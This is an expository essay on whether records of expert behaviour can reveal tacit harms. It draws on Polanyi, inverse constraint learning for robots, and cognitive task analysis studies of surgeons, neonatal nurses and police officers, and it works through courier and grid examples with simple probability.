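# Can demonstrations reveal tacit harms that experts avoid but cannot articulate?

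## Tacit knowledge and what can be inferred from what experts never do

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot, or does not, put into words. For example, native English speakers say "big red dog" and avoid "red big dog". The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf* points out that most of them agree the reversed phrase sounds wrong without knowing why. Observers can still detect the avoidance. When linguists counted adjective pairs in large electronic collections of language, 78% of the data followed the usual order.

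A surgeon may never cut in a certain place, or a driver may never close a certain gap, without being able to say why. Can an observer who has only a record of what such experts do infer what they avoid and, which is harder, the harm that avoiding it prevents? A tacit harm here means a bad outcome that an expert's avoidance prevents and that the expert does not name when asked.

Even "red big dog" may cause a small harm. According to the linguist profiled in *Gregory Scontras* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2026), someone who hears "big brown box" first picks out the boxes, then the brown ones, then the big brown one. People agree more readily about what is brown than about what is big, so putting the less subjective word next to the noun makes the listener less likely to pick the wrong box. If Scontras is right, this habit prevents misunderstandings that speakers have never thought about.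 But it may simply be how English speakers talk, and the count of adjective pairs would be 78% in either case.

### What people know and cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to riding the bicycle, which Polanyi calls focal awareness. The cyclist is aware of the muscular acts that keep the bicycle upright only by relying on them, which he calls subsidiary awareness. People describe what they attend to, so a cyclist's account of riding leaves out the muscular acts. A cyclist may even have an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works and still ride without trouble.

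Polanyi also held that the two kinds of awareness exclude each other. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball spoils the stroke. This is a problem for interviews, because experts who are asked to describe the particulars of a skill have to stop using them in the ordinary way. Their answers may be incomplete or even false.

Some of his evidence directly concerns avoidance. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when the experimenters asked them to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones.

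Not every silence is of this kind, and it helps to separate three cases. In the mildest, the expert could give the reason but nobody has asked. Polanyi mentions an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe in which some participants knew what they were avoiding, and behaved differently from those who avoided the shocks without knowing. When experts know what they are avoiding, interviewing them takes less effort than inferring their reasons from a record of their behaviour, which is mainly useful for deciding what to ask about.

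In other cases experts can put what they know into words with help. Motion studies break a skilled movement into its parts and can identify some of the muscular acts in it. Polanyi accepts that people can readily notice such particulars once someone has pointed them out, though he adds that motion studies are always incomplete, since nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments. A record of what an expert avoids could help in the same way. An interviewer could show a nurse an option she has passed over forty times and ask about it, which is a much easier question than "how do you do your job?" Researchers can measure how much surgeons and nurses leave out when they describe their work without such prompts.

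Finally, people cannot articulate some things at all. Hefferline and his collaborators found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a twitch so slight that they could not feel it, and so could not have described it in an interview. The researchers could observe the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical current a million times.

Demonstrations would be most valuable in this last case, but it is also the least well established. In *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition*, Tran and Pashler (2017) had people play a game in which a cartoon demon vanished behind a screen and reappeared on the left or right. For some players, the height of the demon's horns perfectly predicted the side. Players who worked this out for themselves waited for the demon where it would reappear. Those who could not state the rule did no better than a control group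 whose demons moved unpredictably, so there was no sign of a skill that players had but could not describe.

Work on learned fear is less clear-cut. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, tested the common belief that people can learn a danger signal without being aware of it. They used interviews to separate the 50 participants who had noticed what preceded a loud noise from the 31 who had not, and found that awareness shaped the brain responses they recorded. By contrast, *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* reports that unaware participants still distinguished the threatening cue from the safe one, though less sharply. It notes that these participants may have learned implicitly, or may just have had trouble putting the connection into words.

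An interview transcript often doesn't show whether an expert was unable to say something or just didn't say it. This is perhaps one reason why Ambrosini and Bowman, in *Tacit knowledge*, complained that researchers still had no settled way to measure the concept. The laboratory participants were also beginners at an artificial task, and years of practice may well leave knowledge that a short experiment does not. Still, the results suggest that much of what experts leave unsaid belongs to the middle case, knowledge they could state if given the right prompt. If so, an observer who infers from the record that an expert avoids something can often check by asking the expert.

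### Demonstrations, rewards and constraints

To infer anything from behaviour, an observer needs a model of how people choose. The observer applies this model to demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions that a skilled person (or system) produces while doing a task. The model includes a reward, which is a number that scores how well an action serves the stated task, and a constraint, which is a limit on behaviour that holds however much reward breaking it would bring. A constraint differs from a soft cost, which is a penalty that the person will accept if the reward is large enough.

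The usual framework for combining these is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats it as the problem of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and few losses in a network, who optimizes one of them while keeping the others within limits. A courier in a city will serve as an example. The states are the places where the courier can be. The actions are the turns available at each place. The transitions give the probability of arriving at each next place after a given turn, and they depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. Every step brings some reward, for example for saving time, and some steps also carry a cost, for example for riding through a yard where accidents happen. There is a limit on the total cost. In symbols, the courier looks for the way of choosing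 actions, or policy $\pi$, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost (never negative), $\epsilon$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula follows *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), but leaves out the credit that the survey's version gives for randomness in behaviour.

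If $\epsilon$ is zero, the courier may never take a step that carries a cost, because costs cannot be negative and so no other step could offset it. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, the courier may enter the costly yard occasionally, as long as the average cost stays under the limit. No bonus for speed, however large, allows the courier to exceed that limit.

All this describes the forward problem, where the reward and constraints are given and the behaviour follows from them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward that would make it a sensible choice. Inverse constraint learning, the subject of the survey, also starts from behaviour, but it usually takes the reward as known and infers the constraints.

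### The better option that nobody took

Suppose a route through the yard earns a reward of 10, a route around it earns 9, and an experienced courier goes around every time. The numbers come from an example by Liu and colleagues, which doesn't include the courier. Why does the courier give up a point of reward on every trip?

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method for robots to infer limits from demonstrations. If a demonstrator has done a task safely and as efficiently as the limits permit, then every more efficient way of doing it must break a limit that the observer does not yet know about. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same reasoning in terms of reward. If the demonstrator could have earned more reward by acting differently and did not, something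 must have prevented it. Nearly all other work in the field elaborates on this core inference.

A single untaken shortcut shows only that something along it is unsafe. To narrow down the location, Chou and colleagues divide the space of possible behaviour into cells. Every cell that a demonstration passes through counts as safe, and every route more efficient than the demonstrated one must contain at least one unsafe cell. If other demonstrations have passed through all of the shortcut's cells except the yard, then the yard must be unsafe.

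The inference assumes, among other demanding premises, that the demonstrator is good at the task, because a careless courier might miss a better route for no reason. Chou and colleagues can relax this assumption by allowing the demonstrator to be worse than the best safe solution by some known margin, but then fewer untaken options count as evidence. Suppose the courier's trip takes 20 minutes and the courier may be up to 25% slower than the best safe route. The best safe route then takes at least 16 minutes, so an unused route is suspect if it takes less than 16 minutes, but not if it takes 18.

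Another premise is that the observer knows the reward. Chou and colleagues assume this because, if a constraint is treated as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether a person moved in a certain way to avoid the penalty or because that way was better for the task. The assumption remains common. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that all the demonstrations come from one type of expert whose reward is completely known. Its own method sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns separate preferences for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This seems sensible, since some couriers care about speed and others about hills, and a yard that both kinds avoid is stronger evidence of a constraint than a yard that only one kind avoids. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*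 (2026) notes that real experts' demonstrations are also noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features in a model inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

Newer methods use better techniques but still infer constraints from the higher-reward behaviour that experts avoid. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) first use the demonstrations to model how the system moves. They then use that model to generate behaviour that is close to the expert's but would have earned a higher reward, and treat it as an example of what the unknown constraint forbids. This is an advantage in medicine or on the road, because nobody has to carry out the dangerous behaviour to learn that it is dangerous. But the method still assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, at least compared with nearby alternatives,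 and, in its main setting, that the reward is known.

Even if all the premises hold, "something prevented it" is a weak conclusion. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Their method would classify both as constraints. Neither the speed limit nor the weak engine is a harm, although the speed limit presumably exists to prevent one.

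More than one constraint usually fits the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason and illustrate it with a traveller who makes a detour. A barrier in the middle of the map would explain the detour, but so would that barrier plus others in places the traveller had no reason to visit, or a rule forbidding everything the traveller did not do. The standard remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. This preference for simplicity is a reasonable working rule, but it adds no evidence about the expert.

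### Four explanations of an absence

The core inference is mistaken when an option is missing from the record for some reason other than harm. For the courier and the yard, there are four main possible reasons.

The yard may be dangerous, so that going around it prevents a harm. The courier may consider it a poor route, perhaps because the cobbles are hard on the wheels, in which case the observer's figure of 10 was wrong and the explanation is low reward. The courier may go around out of habit, having learned the route from a colleague and never reconsidered it. Habit here includes customs and rules that people follow without regard to their purpose. Or the gate may have been locked every time, in which case the courier had no opportunity to cross the yard and so, strictly speaking, did not avoid it.

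All four leave the same record, in which the yard never appears. They differ in what should happen when something changes.

| Explanation | The shortcut starts to pay much more | The danger goes away | The number of trips grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Courier still goes around, unless the harm is only a soft cost | Courier begins to use the yard | The yard stays absent |
| Low reward | Courier switches to the yard | No change | A few trips through the yard turn up |
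| Habit | Courier still goes around, at least for a while | Courier still goes around | The yard stays absent |
| Lack of opportunity | No change while the gate is locked | No change while the gate is locked | The yard turns up if the gate is sometimes open |

Changing the rewards is a good way to test whether an expert avoids an option because its reward is low. The following example adds numbers to a version of this test by Liu and colleagues. The courier takes a route around the yard worth 9, although the route through it is worth 10. An observer could explain this with a constraint that forbids entering the yard, or with a soft cost of 1.5 for entering it, which lowers the value of that route to 8.5. Both explanations fit every trip so far. Roadworks then lower the value of the route around the yard to 8. Under the constraint, the courier still goes around. Under the soft cost, the courier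 cuts through the yard, because 8.5 is more than 8. A researcher who never sees the rewards change can't tell which explanation is right.

The same example shows that the test is not conclusive. People can weigh a harm against other goals instead of always avoiding it, as drivers do when they accept small risks to save time. A courier who gives in to a large enough bonus has not shown that the yard is harmless. Refusing every bonus doesn't prove that the yard is harmful either, since the courier may just be acting out of habit.

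Harm and habit are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Their rows in the table differ only in the column about the danger going away, and even that prediction depends on the courier noticing the change. Observers can sometimes test for habit by comparing people who learned the job in different places. If only couriers who trained at one depot go around the yard, habit is the more likely explanation, because a harm should affect everyone who uses the yard, whoever taught them. Both explanations can also be true at once. On Scontras's account of adjectives, the speaker acts from habit, and the habit persists because it spares listeners some confusion.

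### The arithmetic of absence

How many times an option must go untaken before its absence is informative depends on how often an unconstrained person would take it. Let $p$ be the probability that such a person would take the option on any one occasion. If the occasions are independent, the probability that they never take it in $n$ occasions is $(1-p)^n$.

Suppose an unconstrained courier would cut through the yard on 10% of trips, since several other routes are about as good. The probability that such a courier never crosses the yard in 50 trips is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so an observer who sees no crossings can fairly conclude that something is keeping the courier out. With only 2 trips, the probability is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the observer should expect to see no crossings and can't conclude anything from their absence.

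The strength of the evidence also depends on how often an unconstrained courier would use the yard. If the yard is so unattractive that such a courier would use it on only 0.1% of trips, the probability of 50 absences is $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.95, so 50 trips without the yard are almost no evidence that the courier is avoiding it. To push the probability of a chance absence below 5%, an observer needs 29 trips if the underlying rate is 10%, and 2,995 trips if it is 0.1%. A trip counts as an opportunity only if the option was possible and would have served the task, and the courier in the 0.1% case has had very few such trips.

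The result therefore depends heavily on $p$, which nobody observes directly. It has to come from a model of what people would do without the constraint. One way to derive it from the reward is the likelihood method that Scobee and Sastry tried on people walking around an obstacle. Where no good model exists, an observer can instead calculate which rates the absences make implausible. Fifty absences make any rate above about 6% implausible at the 5% level, but they don't rule out lower rates.

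The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 10% figure comes from one courier in ten who always uses the yard, while the other nine never do. Fifty trips by five couriers then amount to five independent observations rather than fifty, and the probability of seeing no one in the yard is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. Expert records often cover many occasions but only a few people, who may all have trained together.

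The models that Liu and colleagues survey also assume that experts occasionally choose an inferior option, so a merely unattractive action should eventually appear in the record, and only an impossible or forbidden one should never appear. Long records are therefore valuable, but they are also more likely to contain a lapse, and a single lapse prevents Scobee and Sastry's method from learning the constraint it violates. The method could not learn adjective order, which holds in 78% of the data, although hardly any English speaker doubts that the preference is real.

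Even in the best case, with a reliable $p$ of 10%, independent trips and no lapses, the figure of 0.005 rules out only the possibility that an unconstrained courier missed the yard by chance. It does not separate harm from habit, because both predict that the yard will be absent from every trip. If an observer starts with one-third credence each in harm, habit, and free choice at a rate of 10%, then after 50 absences free choice falls to about 0.3%, and harm and habit each rise to just under 50%. Another 5,000 absences would still leave harm and habit at about 50% each. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the corresponding result for rewards, that no estimation method using only behaviour can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour.

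The observer could better distinguish harm from habit by watching what the courier does once the danger is gone. Suppose the city makes the yard safe, the courier knows it, and the pay is unchanged. If the courier avoided the yard because of harm, they should return to using it on about 10% of trips, and the probability of another 50 trips without it would again be 0.005. If they avoided it out of habit, another 50 absences would be expected. Those absences would shift the odds toward habit by a factor of nearly 200, whereas the same number before the change could not shift them at all. But someone has to know which feature of the yard was dangerous in order to remove it, and when the harm is tacit, the courier cannot tell them.

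## What surgeons and nurses leave out when they explain their work

A trainee learns from a surgeon only what the surgeon puts into words or happens to show, so researchers in medical education have compared what surgeons say about a procedure with a fuller list of what it involves. One figure from this work is widely repeated. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023), in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, write that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, meaning those they no longer have to think about. If experts really could articulate only 30% of what they know, interviews would be a poor way to learn what they avoid, and researchers would have to rely mostly on records of their behaviour.

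### Where the 30% comes from

Frerejean and colleagues cite a 2014 handbook chapter by Richard Clark, an education researcher, for the 30% figure, which probably goes back to an experiment he published two years earlier. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to put a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past the damage, into an injured femoral artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory. Five described it with surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them. One, picked at random, went through a long structured interview. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, so they described about 30%. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, Yates, Feldon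 and Clark give the 70% as a fact about experts in general, without mentioning surgeons or shunts.

Two other studies support this. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy (an inspection of the large bowel with a flexible camera) to junior residents, and told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons, used the interviews to list 26 steps and 16 decision points, and checked which of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar comparison for a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. In that study, the researchers brought in three more surgeons to help build the list.

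| Procedure | Surgeons | Reference standard | Actions left out | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 | List from interviews with the same 3 surgeons | 39–54% (50–74% for how to do them) | 57–75% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 3 | List of 46 items, built with 3 more surgeons | 51% (87% for how to do them) | 73% |
| Femoral artery shunt | 10, of whom 9 worked unaided | Apparently the protocol from the structured interview, which an 11th surgeon approved | – | Nearly 70% |

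The results agree fairly well across the three procedures. In both studies that scored actions and decisions separately, surgeons were more likely to mention what to do than how to do it. But the percentages are based on small counts. The cricothyrotomy list contained only five decisions, so 73% is eleven omissions out of a possible fifteen. Sullivan and colleagues used a single analyst, and they acknowledge that different experts might have produced different results.

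The reference lists are a bigger problem. When a surgeon leaves out an item, this shows only that at least one colleague (or the same surgeon, on another occasion) thought it belonged on the list, not that the surgeon makes that decision but cannot put it into words. For example, one decision on the colonoscopy list is whether to give glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. A surgeon who never gives it would have no reason to mention it, and would still lose a point. The 30% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of decisions on a pooled list that a surgeon mentions without prompting.

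### Observing, interviewing and cross-checking

The structured interviews in these studies are a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for recording the judgements behind a skilled performance as well as its visible steps. In most versions, researchers observe the performance, interview the expert about what they saw, and then ask other experts to check the results.

Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, used a short version of task analysis to study how doctors insert a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. The researchers set up a mannequin as a patient with low blood volume, which makes the task harder. An emergency physician inserted a catheter into it while explaining the procedure as if to a first-year resident. He then went through the steps again from memory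 and added anything he had left out.

In the interview that followed, the researcher played back the video, paused it at each step and asked the physician what information had led him to act as he did, what could have happened as a result, and what else would have been useful to know. The researcher also asked whether he could have done something different at that point, and why he preferred what he did. This last question is the most relevant to avoidance, because it comes close to asking what he avoids and why.

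For the cross-check, the researchers sent a survey to 52 doctors and received 13 usable replies. The replies added no new steps, but they supplied most of the decision points. Three more physicians then reviewed the combined list, tried it on the mannequin and made only minor changes, such as moving one step later. The final list had 29 steps and 39 decision points. The process took about four hours of the experts' scheduled time, not counting the survey, whereas Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours of work.

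Cross-checking removes the quirks of a single expert. It is less useful against habits that a whole profession shares, because the experts who review the list may have learned them too. Reviewers are also not always independent. In *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 endoscopists thinking aloud as they worked, questioned nine of them about their own videos, and had six experts review the result. Two of the six had taken part in the first stage.

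What experts mention also depends on who interviews them. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* reports that knowing how to run such an interview is itself largely implicit, so the researchers had to analyse an expert interviewer's transcripts to find out what the interviewer was doing. Experts may therefore leave something out because the interviewer didn't ask a question that a better one would have asked.

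### The nurses who called it intuition

The best-known success of this approach comes from neonatal intensive care. Premature babies can develop infections that become life-threatening within hours, and experienced nurses sometimes recognise an infection before laboratory tests confirm it. *Critical Decision Method* (Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 1993) examines how they do this.

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis that starts from a real incident in which an expert's judgement made a difference. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer and the expert then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert's understanding changed or they could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard and expected. The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions, such as what a less experienced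 colleague might have missed or done wrong.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses. At first, many of them put their judgement down to intuition or experience, or said that the baby just didn't look right. When the interviewers took them through particular cases, the nurses described specific signs, such as a change in skin colour, unusual sluggishness or trouble with feeding. A single sign was often slight and had an innocent explanation. The nurses were responding to several signs together, and to how the baby had changed since earlier in the shift.

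The researchers then compared these cues with the medical literature and training materials of the time. Of the 70 cues the nurses used, 25 did not appear there, and some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The interviews had therefore brought out knowledge that the nurses had not been able to state. Researchers still use this approach for the same problem. Militello (2026), a retrospective on three decades of cognitive task analysis, includes a case study on training people to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

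The study relies on interviews, a weakness that matters for any attempt to infer harms from experts' accounts. Nurses tend to remember the cases in which they were right. A sign that turns up in their stories may also turn up in many healthy babies, and the interviews cannot show how often. A nurse may also have pieced together a plausible reason afterwards, as Polanyi's shocked participants may have done when they named the wrong syllables. The 25 new cues were good hypotheses, but someone still had to test them on babies whose outcomes were known.

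The nurses could also say from the start that they were worried about infection, but they had trouble explaining how they could tell it was near. The infection was therefore not a tacit harm. Cases like this, where experts can name a harm but struggle to explain how they detect it, may well be more common than tacit harms.

### How many omissions are things not to do?

None of the three omission studies answers this. The researchers counted actions and decisions (and, for the cricothyrotomy, items of clinical knowledge) but did not count warnings or prohibitions separately.

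Only one of the 16 decision points on the colonoscopy checklist mentions harm. At that point, the surgeon has to determine how far to push the instrument without causing any. Sullivan and colleagues published each surgeon's total but not the item scores, so we can't tell who left this one out. Any colorectal surgeon can explain that pushing too hard may tear the bowel, but it is much more difficult to say how hard is too hard, which is the same kind of problem the nurses had.

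One mention in 16 probably understates how much of the surgeons' knowledge concerns avoidance, because researchers word these lists as things to do. Riggle and colleagues followed the colonoscopy team in starting every decision point with "Identify", "Determine" or "Consider", which makes it awkward to write "never". In one item, the doctor must determine that the guide wire is secure at all times. In practice this means never letting go of the wire, since a loose one can slip into the patient's vein. To get a fair count, researchers would have to go back to the interviews and sort the items by meaning.

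Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought this kind of knowledge was badly neglected. In *Negative Expertise* (1994), he argued that people usually describe experts as people who know what to do, although much of competence is knowing what not to do. Such knowledge is easy to miss because nothing happens when it works. According to Minsky, a person may either think of a bad option and suppress it, or have learned to turn away earlier in their thinking, so that the option never comes to mind.

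Minsky's distinction between rejecting a bad option and never thinking of it is useful for interviews, though he offered it as a theory of the mind and did not measure anything. A physician who thinks of a bad option and rejects it can describe it when asked what else he could have done. If the option never occurs to him, he may truthfully say that there was no alternative. A record of his actions would look the same in both cases.

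Experts can say a lot about harm when asked about it directly. In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues recorded one coronary bypass operation and cut the video into 14 clips, one for each main step. They showed the clips to three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, they asked about decisions, communication, possible problems and how to prevent them. The nine experts identified 43 pitfalls, 33 decision points and 38 strategies for preventing or solving problems. The study didn't test what experts would say without these prompts, so we don't know how many of the pitfalls they would have volunteered. Still, the results suggest that the colonoscopy checklist contains only one harm partly because of the questions the experts were asked.

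Questions about pitfalls can also miss harms, because they cover only what can go wrong during steps the team performs. If surgeons have learned never to take a certain step, there is no clip of it, and nothing prompts anyone to explain why they avoid it.

The critical decision method has a related difficulty, because it needs an incident and a successful avoidance doesn't produce one. Olin, Klinga and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, treat safety as a "dynamic non-event", an absence of accidents that people have to keep producing through their work. They interviewed nine anaesthesia nurses and six anaesthesiologists in three Finnish hospitals. They showed participants charts of how tasks and interruptions pile up as a patient goes under anaesthesia, and during an unexpected complication later on, then asked them to reflect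 on similar situations in their own work rather than recall a memorable emergency.

The participants talked about planning a day ahead, preparing for emergencies and watching the mood of the surgical team. They also described adapting their work within safe boundaries. These accounts are useful for designing a hospital, but they are too general for an observer to learn which actions lie outside those boundaries. The interviews were short, with a median of 31 minutes, and longer ones about specific actions the participants did not take would perhaps have revealed more.

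One anaesthesiologist's remark shows how hard it can be to separate harm from habit. When this doctor joined the department, it was annoying that the staff always did things the same way, as if by "an unwritten law". Later the doctor decided that standardization was much safer. If so, departing from the routine can be dangerous just because colleagues do not expect it, even when the alternative would have been equally good had everyone adopted it.

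### What remains after probing

The surgeons supplied much of the missing material once an interviewer asked for it, so they still had access to that knowledge. This counts against Sullivan and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that experts have lost access to what they know.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 items on the list (44%) before any prompting in the interview, and 31 (66%) with prompting. By this rough measure, the interviewer's questions recovered 11 of the 26 missing items, a little over 40%. The same surgeons had covered about 40% of the list while teaching, nearly the same share as in the unprompted part of the interview, so the demands of teaching do not seem to explain why they left so much out.

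That leaves 15 items, about a third of the list, that the average surgeon did not mention even with help. Surgeons may be unable to articulate some of these, but they may also have left items out because they disagree with them or because the interviewer didn't ask the right question.

The studies also have a more basic limit because researchers built the reference lists from what surgeons said. Anything that no surgeon can put into words is missing from every list, so leaving it out isn't counted as an omission. The omission rates are therefore good evidence that experts forget to mention things they could explain, but they provide almost no evidence for or against experts having knowledge they cannot explain at all.

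In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because of how they relate to one another. They may be keeping a secret or misjudging what the listener already knows. Sometimes nobody has realised that the knowledge matters. Most of what the interviewers recovered from the surgeons and nurses seems to be of this kind.

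Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist, although a scientist may be able to work out the mechanics. The force that a surgeon applies during a colonoscopy is probably an example. One of the endoscopists whom Zupanc and colleagues recorded spoke of using very little pressure to ease the instrument through a diseased stretch of bowel. Another described how a loop in the instrument straightens with a kind of clunk. A trainee learns from this that there is something to feel, but not how much pressure is too much. Demonstrations have their clearest advantage over interviews here, because a force sensor on the instrument could measure the pressure. If experienced endoscopists never exceed a certain force at a certain bend, even when pushing harder would get them through faster, an observer has found a limit that the endoscopists could not have stated.

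Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins thinks people acquire it only by taking part in that community's life. His example is cycling in traffic, which requires understanding what other road users expect, and those expectations differ from country to country. The anaesthesia department's unwritten law may be partly collective, and so may a nurse's sense of when not to interrupt a surgeon. A record from one hospital would show that nurses stay silent at certain moments, but not whether the same silence is right in another hospital, where surgeons may expect nurses to speak up.

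### Stopping the scene

Some researchers now use a method that falls between an interview and a record of behaviour. They play a video of a realistic situation, stop it just before something important happens, and ask viewers what will happen next and what they would do. Psychologists call this temporal occlusion. Researchers have long used it to study sport, and have found that skilled tennis players predict the direction of a serve better than novices when they can see only part of the movement.

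*Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* (McGuigan, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for making such scenes and applies it to police patrol work. The researchers first held a workshop with four experienced police teachers, which produced ten possible scenarios. Nine police teachers then rated each scenario for realism and for how well it would separate skilled officers from less skilled ones. The researchers filmed six of the scenarios with actors, using a head-mounted camera to show the officer's point of view, and kept four after pilot tests. They have not yet tested whether experts and novices respond differently to these scenes, but they cite two earlier studies that used body-camera footage, in which more experienced officers were less inclined to use force.

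That is an avoidance, and the method solves some of the problems with ordinary records. Every viewer faces the same situation with the same options, so lack of opportunity cannot explain why some of them don't use force. The novices' choices also provide an estimate of how often people without the expertise would choose an option, which is usually missing. Suppose 30% of novices would draw a weapon when a certain scene stops, and none of 20 experienced officers would. If experienced officers were as likely to draw as novices, the probability that none of the 20 would do so is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008.

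This comparison still does not show whether the experienced officers are avoiding harm or following habit, since they may all have trained under the same rules. But researchers can edit a scene in ways they could never alter a real arrest or operation. They could film the same encounter with the suspect's hands visible, or without the bystander, and see which change makes experienced officers willing to act. Unlike an observer of the courier's yard, they don't have to know in advance what is dangerous, because they can test one feature after another at little risk to anyone.

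Stopped scenes could also help researchers study options that would not occur to an expert. McGuigan and colleagues describe earlier work on encounters between soldiers and civilians in which a panel of experts ranked a set of possible responses and gave their reasons. Experts who rank a list have to consider the bad options too, including any they would not have thought of. If they agree on the worst option but cannot explain why it is worst, researchers have a promising case of tacit knowledge to investigate.

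The method is limited because people may not do what they say they would do, particularly when the real situation is frightening or physically demanding, and because a video cannot convey the resistance an endoscopist feels. All ten police scenarios also end in violence, so an officer who notices the pattern will start to expect an attack. Some scenarios would have to end peacefully to show whether restraint depends on the danger.

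Larger samples are feasible, at least with simulators. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anesthesiologists work through simulated emergencies and interviewed them about their decisions. With that many participants, researchers could test whether a practice comes from habit by comparing doctors who trained in different hospitals.

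## People walking around an obstacle: inferring where they will not step

Interviews and stopped scenes both depend on experts answering questions. Researchers who have only a record of behaviour need a model of what people would do if they had nothing to avoid. A good test of such a model is a task in which everyone already knows what people avoid. Scobee and Sastry used the paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. They gave these paths to an algorithm, with no information about the obstacle, and checked whether it could infer where people would not step.

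### Shorter paths that nobody took

Their method builds on the work of Chou and colleagues, who infer limits by generating the better paths that a demonstrator passed up. A computer starts from the demonstrated path and changes it by a random amount in a random direction. It keeps the new path if it is physically possible and scores lower on the cost function than the original, then repeats.

If the demonstrator was efficient, every path the computer keeps breaks an unknown limit somewhere, but it's hard to tell where on a long path. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary just a small part of the demonstrated path and keep the rest fixed. If they change only one point, the violation must be at that point.

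An example on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area shows the benefit of considering the shorter paths that demonstrators did not take. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations show that the cells they cross are safe, which leaves 256 maps. Adding the shorter paths leaves only 3. More demonstrations would not distinguish these three, because they differ in two cells and no shorter path goes through just one of the two.

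Chou and colleagues prove that even with unlimited demonstrations, an observer can be certain that a cell is unsafe only if it lies within one step of the forbidden area's edge. To be certain, the observer has to know that every other cell on a better path that nobody took is safe. A path to the middle of a large forbidden area crosses other unsafe cells first, and any of those could be the reason nobody took it. If a surgeon stays out of a whole region, demonstrations could show where it begins, but not whether all of it is dangerous.

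What an observer can learn also depends on the demonstrator's goal. If someone who wants a short path walks in a straight line, the observer learns nothing about the ground on either side, because no shorter path exists.

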